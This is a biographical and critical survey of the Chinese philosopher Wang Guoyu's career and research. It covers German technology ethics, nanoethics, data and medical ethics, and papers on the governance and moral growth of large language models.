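# Wang Guoyu (王国豫): education, career and work in the ethics of technology

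## Education and university posts

Wang Guoyu (王国豫) is a Chinese philosopher who works on the ethics of technology. She is a professor at the School of Philosophy of Fudan University in Shanghai. Since November 2022 she has also directed the Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future, which Fudan runs with the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the national umbrella body of China's scientific societies. She took her first degree at Fudan and a master's degree in Berlin, spent two decades in the northeastern port city of Dalian with a long attachment to Stuttgart, and returned to Fudan in 2016.

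Technology ethics (*Technikethik* in German) is the study of what is right and wrong in developing, using and governing technology. The field started late. Grunwald argues in *Technology assessment* that people rarely saw technology as a social problem while it seemed to bring mainly economic or practical advantages, and that this changed only when they became aware of ecological dangers and "limits to growth". The Chinese term *keji lunli*, the ethics of science and technology, is broader. Wang Shuo argues in *The Identity Dilemma in S&T Ethics Research* that it now extends beyond both research ethics and technology ethics and refers to the social ethics of a whole technological age.

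The term "dialectics of nature" recurs throughout Wang Guoyu's career. It refers to the Marxist tradition from which China's philosophy of science and technology grew. The name comes from an unfinished work by Friedrich Engels, and Chinese societies and journals in the field still use it.

The dates in this section come from two official Fudan University biographies. *Wang Guoyu*, on the School of Philosophy's website, has the fuller list of posts, and *Guoyu Wang* (2026), on the website of the institute she directs, adds the month of each degree. Their wording is otherwise almost identical, so neither independently confirms the other. Both are essentially curricula vitae, so they are good evidence for titles and dates but poor evidence for what Wang did in a post or why she left it.

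| Dates | Institution | Study or post |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 – July 1984 | Fudan University | B.A., Department of Philosophy |
| July 1984 – September 1989 | Fudan University | Teaching assistant in philosophy |
| 1991 – November 1997 | Freie Universität Berlin | M.A. in philosophy and German language and literature |
| January 1996 – July 2002 | Dalian University of Foreign Languages | Lecturer |
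| July – October 2000 | Otto von Guericke University Magdeburg | Visiting scholar in philosophy |
| August 2002 – December 2017 | Dalian University of Technology | Associate professor, then professor from December 2007 |
| August – October 2003 | Otto von Guericke University Magdeburg | Visiting scholar in philosophy |
| 2005 – July 2007 | Dalian University of Technology, with the University of Stuttgart | Ph.D., Department of Philosophy |
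| August 2005 – August 2008 | University of Stuttgart | Visiting professor of philosophy |
| March 2016 – present | Fudan University | Professor, School of Philosophy |

### From Fudan to Berlin and Dalian

Wang began teaching at Fudan in the month she graduated and stayed for five years. The next entry is for Berlin in 1991, between fifteen and twenty-seven months after she left Fudan.

Wang's M.A. from Berlin took about six years and covered two subjects. It was probably a Magister Artium, which German universities then awarded as the first full degree in the humanities, usually after at least five years of study in a combination of subjects. It was more substantial than the one- or two-year master's course that the English term now suggests.

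She was a lecturer at Dalian University of Foreign Languages by January 1996, twenty-two months before the date of her Berlin degree. She may have finished her thesis from China, or the examination and formalities may have taken a long time. The post drew on the German half of her training. She also directed an institute for the literature of the German-speaking countries, and none of Fudan's entries for those years before 2000 concerns philosophy.

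That changed in 2000, when Wang spent about three months in the philosophy department at Magdeburg on a scholarship from the German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD). The DAAD funded another visit with a scholarship in 2003. Fudan gives no research topic or host for either visit. Between the two visits, in August 2002, Wang moved within the city to Dalian University of Technology.

### The doctorate

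Dalian University of Technology awarded Wang her doctorate in July 2007, after joint training with the University of Stuttgart, which hosted part of her study. Her German degree is the master's from Berlin, so descriptions of her as holding a German doctorate are wrong.

The mistake is easy to make because her doctoral study falls almost entirely within a three-year visiting professorship at Stuttgart. For about two years she was a doctoral candidate and associate professor at Dalian while also a visiting professor at Stuttgart. Sources disagree on whether she still holds a Stuttgart post. Fudan ends the appointment in August 2008, but the Advanced Institute of Humanities and Social Sciences at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China (AI-HSS, 2025) lists her as a current guest professor there in a notice for a lecture by Wang in December 2025. Either the connection resumed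 later or the notice repeats an old title.

Fudan does not give the thesis title or name the supervisor or the host in Stuttgart. The AI-HSS notice lists *The Theoretical Construction of Technology Ethics* among Wang's works. The title would suit a doctoral thesis, but the notice does not connect it with the degree.

The best clue to Wang's time at Stuttgart comes from the work of Christoph Hubig, a philosopher of technology who gave his inaugural lecture there in 1997 and later worked at Darmstadt. *Veröffentlichungen* (Hubig, 2024), a complete list of his publications and lectures, includes a talk at Dalian University of Technology in July 2005, one month before Wang's Stuttgart appointment began. It also lists a 2007 article in the Chinese journal *Philosophical Research*, on technology ethics in the framework of socio-technical systems, with "G. Wang" as co-author. This is almost certainly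 Wang Guoyu, who received her doctorate that year.

Hubig gave five lectures at Fudan in September and October 2017, when Wang was a professor there. Their connection seems to have continued after she moved to Shanghai, though he also lists a guest professorship at Fudan in 2011, five years before her move, so he had other contacts in the city. A joint article and a series of visits are good evidence that the two worked together, but not that he supervised or even hosted her.

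### Fifteen years at Dalian University of Technology

Wang was already an associate professor when she began her doctorate. She became a full professor in December 2007, five months after receiving it, and in June 2008 gained the right to supervise doctoral students, which Chinese universities grant separately from the professorship. She was still a visiting professor at Stuttgart on both dates.

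Her administrative work had started much earlier. In December 2002, four months after arriving, she became deputy director of the EU Research Center and the Center for German Philosophy of Technology. She later became director of both and held those posts until August 2017. Fudan University does not give the date she became director, and the 2026 biography omits the centres.

Philosophy of technology is broader than technology ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, the field has for most of the past century and a half dealt mainly with what technology means for society and culture, and less with technology itself.

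Hubig's list gives some idea of the German work that reached Dalian in those years, though neither Fudan nor AI-HSS describes what the centre for German philosophy of technology did. In 2005 Li Wenchao and the Dalian scholar Liu Zeyuan published a Chinese volume, *A Study of German Philosophy of Technology*. It contains Hubig's papers on technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely effects, and on technology ethics as a "provisional morality", a set of working rules for acting while knowledge is incomplete. Hubig, Liu, Li and the philosopher Hans Poser also published a debate there on the history of the German-language field. In September 2010 Hubig returned to Dalian to give two lectures on technology ethics in Germany and two on the challenge of nanotechnology. AI-HSS lists *Studies in German Philosophy of Technology* among the books Wang helped to compile, and this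 is quite possibly the 2005 volume under a slightly different English title.

Wang also held administrative posts at the university. From March 2015 to August 2017 she was deputy director of its Office of Scientific Research. According to an AI-HSS notice, she was also vice dean of the School of Humanities and chair of the Department of Philosophy, which awarded her doctorate, but the notice gives no dates for either post. It also lists her as "Vice Dean of the Research Institute", which is probably another translation of her title at the research office.

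### Dalian and the Northeast school

Dalian was a good place for a philosopher of technology. According to Liu Baojie of Qufu Normal University, the discipline in China had grown up largely in the industrial northeast. Liu's *The Historical Development and Practical Rationale of Philosophy of Technology in China* (2026) begins with 1956, when the Chinese Academy of Sciences set up a research group on the dialectics of nature. The early work was about method and close to engineering practice. In 1960 scholars at Harbin Institute of Technology, including Guan Shixu, published an article on the internal contradictions of a machine tool built from modular blocks. Mao Zedong took a strong interest in it, and the Party journal *Hongqi* reprinted it. Philosophy of technology became a separate discipline only after its first national conference, held in Chengdu in November 1985.

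The "Northeast school", as Liu Baojie calls it, formed in the following years around research units at three technical universities: Northeastern University in Shenyang, Harbin Institute of Technology and Dalian University of Technology. Liu Zeyuan, who co-edited the 2005 volume, was one of its leaders, along with Guan and the Shenyang philosopher Chen Changshu. From 1993 Northeastern University ran a doctoral programme with philosophy of technology as its main field. In 1999 Chen published *Introduction to the Philosophy of Technology*, which Liu Baojie considers the first systematic account of the Chinese discipline.

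The school's members shared a research programme that started from "artificial nature", the part of nature that people have remade, and examined technical activity through people's relations to nature and to one another. Its central topic was technological innovation. Liu Baojie takes this description, and the school's name, from an essay by Liu Zeyuan that Dalian University of Technology Press published in 2002, the year Wang arrived. The claim to a common doctrine therefore comes from one of the school's own leaders. The doctoral programme and the three research units are stronger evidence that a school existed.

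Wang joined just as interests were shifting. Liu describes 2001 to 2015 as a period of translating and assessing foreign philosophy of technology, and gives as an example a series of books from Northeastern's doctoral programme. The first set, from 2001 to 2003, is mostly about innovation. Later sets address the ethical limits of technology, including titles on high-technology ethics (2005) and the ethical regulation of modern technology (2007), and introduce Russian, Soviet and above all American thought. Of the 46 titles Liu lists, only one, on the international reception of Marx, names Germany or a German thinker. The list is a sample from one university, but it suggests there was a lot of room for someone who had studied philosophy in Berlin and could read the German debate in the original.

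It is unclear whether Wang belonged to the Northeast school. Liu Baojie does not mention her. She worked for fifteen years at one of its three universities and presumably knew its Dalian members well, but her subject was not close to the school's main concerns. Her book on German technology ethics, published in 2018 after she had left, belongs more to the reception of foreign theory than to the philosophy of innovation.

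### Return to Fudan

Wang became a professor at Fudan's School of Philosophy in March 2016, twenty-seven years after leaving her assistantship there, and took over its Center for Biomedical Ethics that November. According to Fudan's dates, she kept her posts at the two centres and the research office in Dalian for another seventeen months, and her professorship there for twenty-one. Fudan gives no reason for this overlap, her return or any of her earlier moves. A gradual handover would explain the overlap, since she had doctoral students to finish supervising and a national project on the ethics of advanced technologies that ran from 2012 to 2018.

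Her range widened at Fudan. The courses Fudan University lists under her name include environmental and biomedical ethics, virtue ethics, and two on artificial intelligence. AI-HSS also names her as director of a Center for Applied Ethics and gives her rank as "Second-Class Professor", the second-highest of China's four grades of full professor. Fudan University's *Dean*, her profile as head of the institute with CAST, still includes German philosophy of technology among her research fields.

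## Research on German technology ethics and nanotechnology

Wang studied how German philosophers judge technology while she was at Dalian, and she used their work in writing about nanotechnology, the study and engineering of matter at a scale of about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Two grants from the National Social Science Fund of China (NSSFC) funded most of this work. Fudan University lists them as a project on the theoretical foundations and social mechanisms of German technology ethics (2009–2012) and a major project, the fund's top grade, on ethical issues in advanced technologies (2012–2018). AI-HSS names Wang as the major project's "chief expert", the fund's term for a project leader.

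The German project almost certainly led to Wang's 2018 book on the same subject. The book has nearly the same title as the project, though it came out six years after the grant ended. The grant also seems to have paid for work on nanotechnology. In a 2011 review of nanoethics (the study of ethical and social questions raised by nanotechnology), Wang and two Dalian colleagues acknowledged an NSSFC grant with a 2009 number.

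The major project's publications are harder to identify. AI-HSS lists two edited volumes that may be connected to it. *Philosophical and Ethical Issues of High Technology* probably came from the project, and *Mindful of Details*, on the safety and ethics of nanotechnology, may have. A 2016 article by Wang and Ma Shiwen on converging technologies (the combination of nanotechnology with biotechnology, information technology and cognitive technology) fits the project's subject and dates.

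AI-HSS also credits Wang with the Chinese translation of *Nature and Power*, a world history of the environment by the German historian Joachim Radkau. Her earlier book, *The Theoretical Construction of Technology Ethics*, covered the theory of the field in general.

### Three German schools

Wang wrote *The Theory and Mechanisms of German Technology Ethics* (德国技术伦理的理论与作用机制, 2018) with several co-authors, whom Fudan's list omits. The publisher, Science Press, says Germany is worth studying because its philosophers developed theories of technology ethics early and its institutions were good at turning those ideas into charters and rules. But the German field was still consolidating during Wang's project. In *Handbuch Technikethik*, Grunwald (2013) considered a handbook of the subject overdue.

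The book compares three schools. Hans Sachsse, a chemist and philosopher, and Hans Lenk, a philosopher at Karlsruhe, represent the ethics of responsibility, which concerns who must answer for what a technology does. Specialisation makes this difficult. In *Responsibility in the technological sciences*, acatech, the German academy of engineering, explains that individuals increasingly rely on what other experts tell them, so responsibility becomes diffuse. Lenk deals with this by breaking the concept of responsibility into parts. Someone is responsible for something, to someone, before some authority and by some standard. One person can also be responsible in several ways at once, for example as the cause of an outcome, through their job, or morally.

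Dieter Birnbacher represents the utilitarian school, which judges a technology by its consequences for everyone it affects, including future generations. The book covers his views on neuroethics and human cloning. A utilitarian mainly asks whom cloning would harm or benefit, and by how much, rather than whether it is wrong in itself.

Armin Grunwald's procedural ethics starts from the fact that people in a modern society disagree about values. Existing laws and norms settle most technical decisions, so these decisions need no special ethical reflection. Ethics is needed where the norms conflict or have gaps, to clarify the disagreement and find a fair way to settle it. This makes the school the closest to technology assessment.

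Dalton-Brown (2012), in *Global Ethics and Nanotechnology*, describes an accident in August 2007 at a poorly ventilated paint factory in China, where seven workers exposed to nanoparticles developed lung disease and two died. It was unclear whether anyone could prove that the particles were the cause. Someone following Lenk would ask who had a duty to ventilate the room and warn the workers, a duty that existed whether or not the particles caused the disease. A utilitarian would weigh the chance and severity of disease against the cost of ventilation. Someone following Grunwald would ask whether the workplace rules covered nanoparticles and, if not, who should help write new ones. All three would probably have required better ventilation, which is cheap. They are more likely to disagree when a precaution is expensive or would delay something valuable, such as a new drug.

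The choice of thinkers is a little surprising. The chapter on schools has no section on Hans Jonas, whose *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) is probably the best-known German work on the subject. It also has none on Günter Ropohl, whose book on ethics and technology assessment is listed as further reading on the *Ethics of technology* page of DRZE, the German reference centre for bioethics. The publisher says that the book concentrates on ideas Chinese scholars knew little about, which may explain the lack of a section on Jonas but not the lack of one on Hubig, Wang's probable co-author in 2007.

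### How German institutions apply ethics

Nearly a quarter of the book covers mechanisms for putting ethics into practice, starting with technology assessment. *Technology assessment in practice and theory* (Fisher, 2019) describes a field more than fifty years old that people have both praised and disputed for the variety of its approaches and its closeness to policymakers. Grunwald's institute in Karlsruhe runs the German federal parliament's own assessment office, which sets out options for parliament. The German Ethics Council, a separate advisory body, gives opinions on what the law should allow, mainly in medicine and the life sciences.

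In 2002 the engineers' association VDI (Verein Deutscher Ingenieure) published ethical principles, which Kitano (2009) analyses in *Characteristics of Technology Ethics in Germany* (ドイツにおける技術倫理の特徴). Under these principles, engineers are responsible for the consequences of their work. When values conflict, they must put, for example, public welfare before private interests, and safety before function and profit. Lenk had already proposed very similar priority rules, so this is a fairly clear case of philosophical ideas becoming a professional standard.

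On public participation, the book covers the media, non-governmental organisations, citizens' forums, workshops and "planning cells". The organisers of a planning cell choose about 25 residents by lot, pay them for several days of their time, let them question experts, and then publish the residents' recommendations. According to Dalton-Brown, trade unions, churches, and consumer and women's associations took part in Germany's NanoDialogue alongside scientists, companies and ministries.

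The last mechanism is self-regulation by companies, and the example is German firms' responsible development of nanotechnology. Voluntary rules can be ineffective. Dalton-Brown reports that few researchers outside a circle of experts knew of the European Commission's voluntary code of conduct for nanotechnology research, and that critics said it lacked "teeth". One proposed remedy was to make public funding depend on compliance.

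The book's sections on nanotechnology, bioethics, information, nuclear power and ecology all end with a short passage on lessons for China. The final chapter mainly surveys Chinese research and the groups that carry it out. Wang's practical proposals are easier to identify in the 2011 review, which recommends early assessment of new technologies, a public say in decisions about them, and international rules.

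### The 2011 review of nanoethics

In *Nanoethics* (纳米伦理), Wang, Gong and Zhang (2011) introduced the field to readers of *Chinese Science Bulletin*, a general science journal. They trace the field partly to fear of nanotechnology. In 1986 the American futurist Eric Drexler warned that self-replicating machines could threaten life on Earth, and the computer engineer Bill Joy repeated the warning in 2000. In 2003 the ETC Group, a campaign group based in Canada, called for a worldwide halt to research.

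The other was fear that opposition would hold the technology back. The United States started a national nanotechnology programme in 2000 and included research on its social effects. But Mnyusiwalla, Daar and Singer found that less than half of the $16–28 million allocated to this research in 2001 was spent, and argued that closing the gap between science and ethics was the only way to avoid a halt to nanotechnology. The philosophers James Moor and John Weckert introduced the term "nanoethics" at conferences in South Carolina and Darmstadt in 2003.

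Some of the early support for nanoethics therefore came from people who wanted nanotechnology to succeed. Wang and her co-authors also want it to succeed. They say that ethical reflection does not mean opposing the technology, and that without a global framework, harmful competition would eventually obstruct its development.

Wang and colleagues also discuss whether nanoethics is a separate discipline. The claim that it is one is exaggerated insofar as privacy and fairness are old topics in medical and computer ethics. They still consider nanoethics a new field of study, because it involves judging a technology that mostly does not yet exist.

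In the review, Wang and colleagues group the main issues under five headings: the safety of materials, privacy, medicine, military use, and the distribution of benefits and risks. On safety, they write that scientists must tell the public, especially workers, what they learn about toxic particles, and that workers have a right to know and choose the risks they take. Their privacy examples include a chip that stores a person's whole genome and medical history, which an employer could use to reject job applicants. On distribution, they draw on Grunwald's distinction between generations. Nanotechnology could benefit future people by saving materials and energy, but it could also increase inequality among people alive today, since its benefits depend on wealth.

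#### An example: artificial red blood cells

The most disputed medical question is human enhancement, the use of technology to improve people's physical or mental abilities. One of the review's examples is an artificial red blood cell, then hypothetical. Such cells could supply a heart attack patient with oxygen for several hours, but a healthy athlete could also use them to get more oxygen to the muscles.

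The same product is used for treatment and enhancement, so a regulator cannot allow one and forbid the other simply by approving or banning the product. The rule has to depend on the user's condition and purpose, and Wang and colleagues think it is very hard to draw a clear line between treatment and enhancement.

The argument for letting the athlete use the cells is that people have always wanted to be stronger and that such choices are part of their freedom. Patrick Lin and his co-authors answer that rules can protect freedom too, and that unrestricted enhancement could create a new inequality between enhanced people and everyone else. This reply has some force. In sport, for example, once one runner uses the cells, the others have to use them or accept a disadvantage, so one runner's choice limits everyone else's.

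Wang and colleagues also report Nicole Hassoun's objection, based on environmental ethics, that enhancement might damage the aesthetic and ecological value of the human species. This objection seems weak here because a few hours of extra oxygen do not change the species. It would apply better to permanent or heritable changes. The review does not choose between these positions.

#### Judging an uncertain technology

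Wang and colleagues see uncertainty as the main difficulty for nanoethics. Scientists do not agree on what counts as nanotechnology, and UNESCO had counted dozens of definitions. Its uses are also hard to foresee because it is an "enabling technology", which makes other things possible but has no single purpose of its own. If regulators wait until the effects are clear, the damage may be irreversible, but if they act earlier, they are judging something partly imaginary. Wang and colleagues adopt Grunwald's view that this uncertainty is no reason to give up on ethics, because people still have to decide what to do and most need an ethical framework when knowledge and experience cannot guide them.

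It describes three methods of assessment:

| Method | How it works | Example or main use |
|---|---|---|
| Prospective | Predicts effects from the properties of a material or technology | Health and environmental risks of nanoparticles |
| Process-tracking | Compares a specific application with existing products | Nano-coatings compared with water-based, solvent and powder coatings |
| Constructive | Assesses each stage, from research to disposal, with the people responsible for it | Preventive measures for each stage |

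The comparison of coatings comes from researchers in Karlsruhe. It produces the firmest evidence of the three methods, but only for products that already exist, so it would be of little use for assessing artificial red blood cells. The constructive method can start earlier. Wang and colleagues cite Steinfeldt's argument that opportunities for prevention are greatest during research and shrink as a technology takes shape.

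They also describe "real-time" assessment, a model by the American scholars David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz in which social scientists work alongside laboratory researchers from the start. The social scientists study earlier cases such as genetically modified food, map who is doing what research, hold public hearings and consensus conferences, and use the results to adjust research goals.

The German influence on the review is clearest in the parts on method. Besides Grunwald and the Karlsruhe group, Wang and colleagues use the work of Ortwin Renn, a risk researcher at Stuttgart, where Wang had been a visiting professor. The review's definition of nanoethics and much of its discussion of enhancement and privacy come from American and Australian authors.

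#### The public and international rules

Wang and colleagues argue that the public has a right to take part in decisions about nanotechnology because taxpayers fund most of the basic research, and because a small number of people usually profit from a new technology while many more bear the risks. They also argue that nanotechnology is unlikely to develop steadily without public support, and they point to Chinese protests over GM rice as a sign that people were demanding more information and choice.

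They also call for international agreement on basic standards, because differences between national laws could hinder joint research and distribute risks unfairly. Their model is a 2007 plan by UNESCO's ethics commission for science, which proposed an expert group to identify the issues, a study of possible international action, and finally a cross-cultural framework with a permanent committee.

According to the 2011 review, work in China had only just begun, the country had almost no voice in the international debate, and the field as a whole had too much risk analysis and too little philosophy. Ferrari (2010), in *Developments in the Debate on Nanoethics*, similarly found that many authors framed ethical issues in terms of risks and benefits. The criticism partly applies to the 2011 review itself, much of which catalogues possible harms, though its passages on enhancement and human autonomy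 go further.

### Can China use the German model?

Some of the German mechanisms that Wang and her co-authors called for had little precedent in China. Dalton-Brown found in 2012 that official concerns about toxic nanoparticles were similar in China and the European Union, but that public participation was fundamentally different. The Chinese debate concentrated on the responsibility of scientists, while the European debate concentrated on governments' accountability to the public. China's experience of participatory assessment was limited to one consensus conference on GM food, held in Beijing in 2008 with 20 members of the public and 5 experts. On this evidence, Lenk's ethics of responsibility would be easier to adopt in China than planning cells.

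Chinese scholars also disagreed about which foreign work to follow. In *On the Style of German Applied Ethics* (论德国应用伦理学的风格), Deng Anqing complains that many Chinese researchers treat American applied ethics as the standard and hardly recognise other styles. His criticism supports Wang's decision to study Germany, though it does not show that German institutions would work in China.

A deeper difficulty is that German and Chinese scholars may mean different things by basic terms. In the German-Chinese volume *The Ethics of Today's Science and Technology*, Li and Poser (2008) report disagreements arising from different ways of seeing and describing shared problems. In a passage that LIT Verlag reprints, they contrast a Western idea of science as the disinterested search for truth with a Chinese one that links science directly to practical use. This contrast is very broad, and plenty of German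 research is also practical.

More recently, Wang Shuo has described a tension in the Chinese field between borrowing international ideas and building an independent body of knowledge at home. This criticism is general and not aimed at Wang Guoyu. In 2021 she published a reply to a "suspicion" raised by the American philosopher Carl Mitcham, but its title refers to "big" and "small" issues in the philosophy of technology and does not indicate that German models were in dispute.

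Wang herself had criticised the imported methods in *Technology Assessment of Nanotechnology Under Uncertainty* (Gong and Wang, 2015). The paper discusses the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge. Early in a technology's development, people know too little to control it well, and by the time they know enough, it is hard to change. Gong and Wang examine constructive and real-time assessment, which the 2011 review had presented favourably, and "vision assessment", which evaluates the futures people imagine for a technology. They object that such models still try to predict the future of nanotechnology and control its direction.

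Gong and Wang propose an action-oriented "feasibility assessment" based on Chinese philosophy, which responds to local circumstances, changes with the times and considers the whole situation. They want people to live with uncertainty rather than try to avoid or control it. This deals with the first half of the dilemma, since decisions no longer depend on a reliable forecast. It is less clear that it deals with the second half, because adjusting to circumstances works only while a technology can still be changed, and Collingridge argued that change becomes difficult once industry and users depend on the technology.

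## Research at Fudan on medicine, data and artificial intelligence

In 2017, Wang was leading a national project at Fudan on ethical, policy and regulatory frameworks for precision medicine, which needs the genomes and medical histories of very large numbers of people. AI-HSS names her as the project's chief scientist. In their 2011 review of nanoethics, she and her colleagues had expressed concern about a chip that could store a person's whole genome and medical history.

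Precision medicine tailors prevention and treatment to a patient's genes, environment and way of life, instead of treating everyone with the same disease alike. To learn which genetic differences matter, researchers have to compare the genomes and health records of many people, most of whom get no direct benefit. Much of the ethics therefore concerns who may use these data, for what purpose, and with whose consent.

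Fudan University lists these projects from 2017 on:

| Years | Funder | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | National Key Research and Development Program | Ethical, policy and regulatory frameworks for precision medicine |
| 2017–2019 | Chinese Academy of Sciences (Academic Divisions) | Big data: its ethics and how society should govern it |
| 2018–2020 | National Natural Science Foundation of China | Chinese research ethics in a global perspective |
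| 2018–2020 | National Natural Science Foundation of China (emergency project) | Governance of research ethics and research integrity |
| December 2023 – December 2024 | Shanghai Science and Technology Commission | Ethics of brain–computer interfaces in the context of big data |
| 2025 – present | NSSFC (major project) | Contemporary bioethical discourses from the perspective of practical philosophy |

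One of Fudan's two biographies of Wang lists a smaller project on digital technology as finished in 2019, while the other lists it as still running. None of the projects has artificial intelligence in its title. Wang's work on AI seems to have grown out of the work on data and to have been funded from other sources.

### Sole and joint work

Fudan's School of Philosophy lists 15 selected articles by Wang from 2020 to 2026. She is the sole author of four, the first author of two and the corresponding author of the other nine. A corresponding author is responsible for a paper after publication, and in China is often the head of the research group or a student's supervisor. A corresponding author presumably agrees with a paper's main claims, but the idea and most of the writing may be someone else's.

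None of the four articles that Wang wrote alone has AI in its title, so her published views on the subject come almost entirely from joint work. Her papers as corresponding author include one on how large medical AI models could put patients at the centre of care (2025), one on identifying the risks of foundation models from an environmental, social and governance perspective (2024), and one on whether implanted brain–computer interfaces threaten a patient's sense of being the same person (2024).

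Wang was the sole author of a short 2023 article on precision medicine, whose title calls for sharing, shared responsibility and shared governance. Her joint papers on medicine include a survey of what people in Chinese cities know and think about genetic testing (2021), a review of research on the social implications of genomics in China (2022), and an article on biobanks, the collections of human samples that such research depends on (2024). In 2020 she and several co-authors urged caution in engineering and synthesising SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19.

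### An ethical order for the digital world

Wang wrote *Constructing Ethical Order of Digital World* (构建数字化世界的伦理秩序, 2021) with the computer scientist Mei Hong. They begin by observing that numbers have long shaped how people see the world and themselves. Digitisation extends this influence by giving people new ways of knowing things, raising productivity, and producing a digital world parallel to the physical one.

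Wang and Mei trace the ethical problems of this world to the people and things in it being virtual and "out of domain". The second term probably translates "disembedding", the British sociologist Anthony Giddens's word for the lifting of social relations out of their local setting. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness knows who is listening and what the doctor may do with the information. Once that information is in a database, it can also reach an insurer or an employer.

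They then describe three existing approaches. One is to criticise "dataism", roughly the belief that data can capture everything important. Another is to build ethics into algorithms and objects, as a speed bump makes drivers slow down whether or not they agree. The third is responsible innovation, which uses law and policy to steer research towards acceptable goals.

Their own proposal is that the country should put as much effort into the public's digital skills as into digital infrastructure, so that people can take part in digital change and in governing it. In 2011 Wang had argued that the public has a right to a say in decisions about nanotechnology, and the 2021 proposal addresses skills people need to use such a right. But even a skilled user who can refuse an app's request for location data cannot inspect a bank's secret credit-scoring system or easily do without a bank. Skills would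 help most where the law also gives people a real choice or a way to complain.

### General AI models as mirrors

A year later Wang was corresponding author of a much more technical paper. *Ethics and governance of general models* (Teng, Wang and Wang, 2022) discusses AI models that developers train on huge amounts of data and then adapt to many tasks. The lead author, Teng Yan, and the third author, Wang Yingchun, worked at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The three authors revised the paper in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and their main example of a language model is GPT-3.

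The argument is based mainly on two properties of these models, emergence and homogenisation. Emergence means that a model's abilities appear during training, without anyone designing them one by one. Homogenisation means that many fields use the same type of network and many products use the same model. Together they create an unusual risk, because a flaw that nobody designed or expected can pass into every product built on the model.

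Teng and colleagues sort the resulting problems into three layers:

- **Algorithms.** Models can fail in ways that people would not. Researchers at Google changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could not see the difference, and a model confidently identified the animal as a gibbon. An OpenAI model took a green apple for an iPod, with 99.7% probability, after someone stuck a label reading "iPod" on it.
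- **Data.** Training data contain private information and social prejudice. When OpenAI tested its image model CLIP on 10,000 photographs of faces, the model was more likely to classify men and people under 20 as criminals, and women as nannies.
- **Computing power.** In one comparison, training a language model released between 0.012 and 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The benefits go mainly to rich countries while poor countries and future generations bear much of the harm from warming.

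The emissions figures come from 2019 and are far out of date, but the argument about fairness does not depend on them. That argument closely resembles the distinction between present and future generations that Wang had earlier taken from Grunwald.

The philosophical part of the paper draws on Don Ihde, an American philosopher who described how technologies mediate between people and the world. People look through some technologies, such as glasses, and read others, such as a dashboard, to learn about the world. Teng and colleagues think a general model works both ways, and they replace Ihde's "human–technology–world" with "human–model (data)–world".

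The change draws attention to two problems. The first is that a model mirrors its training data rather than the world. If "bread and" usually precedes "jam" in the data, the model will suggest "jam", and if the data mostly connect a group of people with crime, the model will reproduce that connection too. The second problem is a lack of transparency. Glasses work because the wearer can see through them, but nobody can fully follow how a large neural network gets from a question to an answer, so it is hard to know when to trust it. Teng and colleagues conclude that people need a larger role in the process.

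A footnote in the paper cites a December 2005 article by Hubig and Wang on value conflicts in technology assessment, published four months after her Stuttgart appointment began. It supports the point that results depend on which data and criteria someone chooses. The article applied this idea to experts assessing technologies, and the paper applies it to the people who select training data. The citation does not show that Wang wrote the whole philosophical section, because Teng, who has a doctorate from Delft, also works on the ethics of technology.

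Many developers removed offensive text from training data with Perspective API, a tool that scores comments for "toxicity". A comment that six out of ten raters call toxic gets a score of 0.6. Teng and colleagues object that this measures how likely people are to find a comment offensive, rather than how bad it is. A mild insult that everyone recognises could therefore score higher than a vicious one that only its targets understand. They also object to companies being the only judges of how customers may use their models, and call for ethics committees from several disciplines, open rules and third-party review.

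The Shanghai laboratory, which helped fund the paper, also develops general models. All the failures the authors attribute to a particular model involve American models, while Chinese models, including the laboratory's own, appear as examples of progress. The criticisms are sound, but they would apply equally to the Chinese models.

### Can a language model grow morally?

Wang is first author of *Possibilities and challenges in the moral growth of large language models* (2025), written with at least three others. Moral growth here means an increase in a model's moral competence, which the paper examines in three areas: basic moral knowledge, judgment in dilemmas, and behaviour. It also considers whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can fully align a model with human values. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they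 prefer, and developers use its scores to train the first.

The framework comes from the American philosopher John Dewey, who described moral development in terms of impulse, habit and character. Impulses are unlearned tendencies to act. Habits are ways of acting that people learn from those around them. Character forms when a person's habits come to work together, so that the person acts consistently in new situations. A child might grab a toy on impulse, learn to share because adults praise it, and eventually share when no adult is there.

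The argument goes as follows:

1. Language models have become more competent morally as developers made them larger and trained them with human feedback.
2. This resembles moral development in people as Dewey described it.
3. Tests on OpenAI's GPT series show a significant improvement, which Dewey's theory can explain as learning from experience with the support of human feedback.
4. The models still do not reach the stage of character, possibly because they lack self-consciousness.
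5. RLHF therefore has limits as a method of alignment, and society also needs outside governance and legal regulation.

The tests use a "beating experiment", presumably a scenario in which one person hits another. Such a scenario can cover all three areas. A model might be asked whether hitting someone is wrong, then whether it is still wrong if it prevents something worse, and finally to help with the beating. The paper was in a philosophy index by 21 December 2024, so every model tested is now about two years old or older, and the results are a poor guide to current systems.

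The tests may not measure moral competence. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that most evaluations mainly test whether a model agrees with people about carefully prepared scenarios, which it can do for the wrong reasons. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes two experiments by Kilov and others. In the first, which used standard scenarios, GPT-4o did significantly better than non-expert humans on four of five measures. In the second, new scenarios hid the morally important facts among irrelevant details and avoided words that would signal them, and the models' apparent advantage did not hold up. Kilov and Lazar belong to the group that wrote the review, so these criticisms are not independent, but the second experiment is strong evidence that familiar wording can make a model look better than it is.

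"Beating" is a morally loaded word, so the objection probably applies to Wang's study. However, Wang and her co-authors also look at behaviour, and they compare GPT models with earlier GPT models, which does not require any claim about humans. The improvement was probably real, but its size is uncertain because newer models may have been trained on more discussions of famous dilemmas.

The fourth step is the weakest. Dewey treats character as an organisation of habits, and it is not obvious why that should require self-consciousness. A simpler explanation for the models of that time is that they could not form or correct habits through their own conduct, because their training ended before anyone used them and they mostly kept nothing from one conversation to the next. If this was the obstacle, engineers might remove it. A defender of the paper could answer that character involves seeing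 an action as one's own and taking responsibility for it, which memory alone does not provide. The paper's conclusion is qualified with "possibly", which is about as much as its evidence supports.

Their practical conclusion holds either way, since people have self-consciousness and often good character but still need laws. Their conclusion about RLHF now applies to less of how models are trained, because developers also use written principles and tasks whose answers a program can check.

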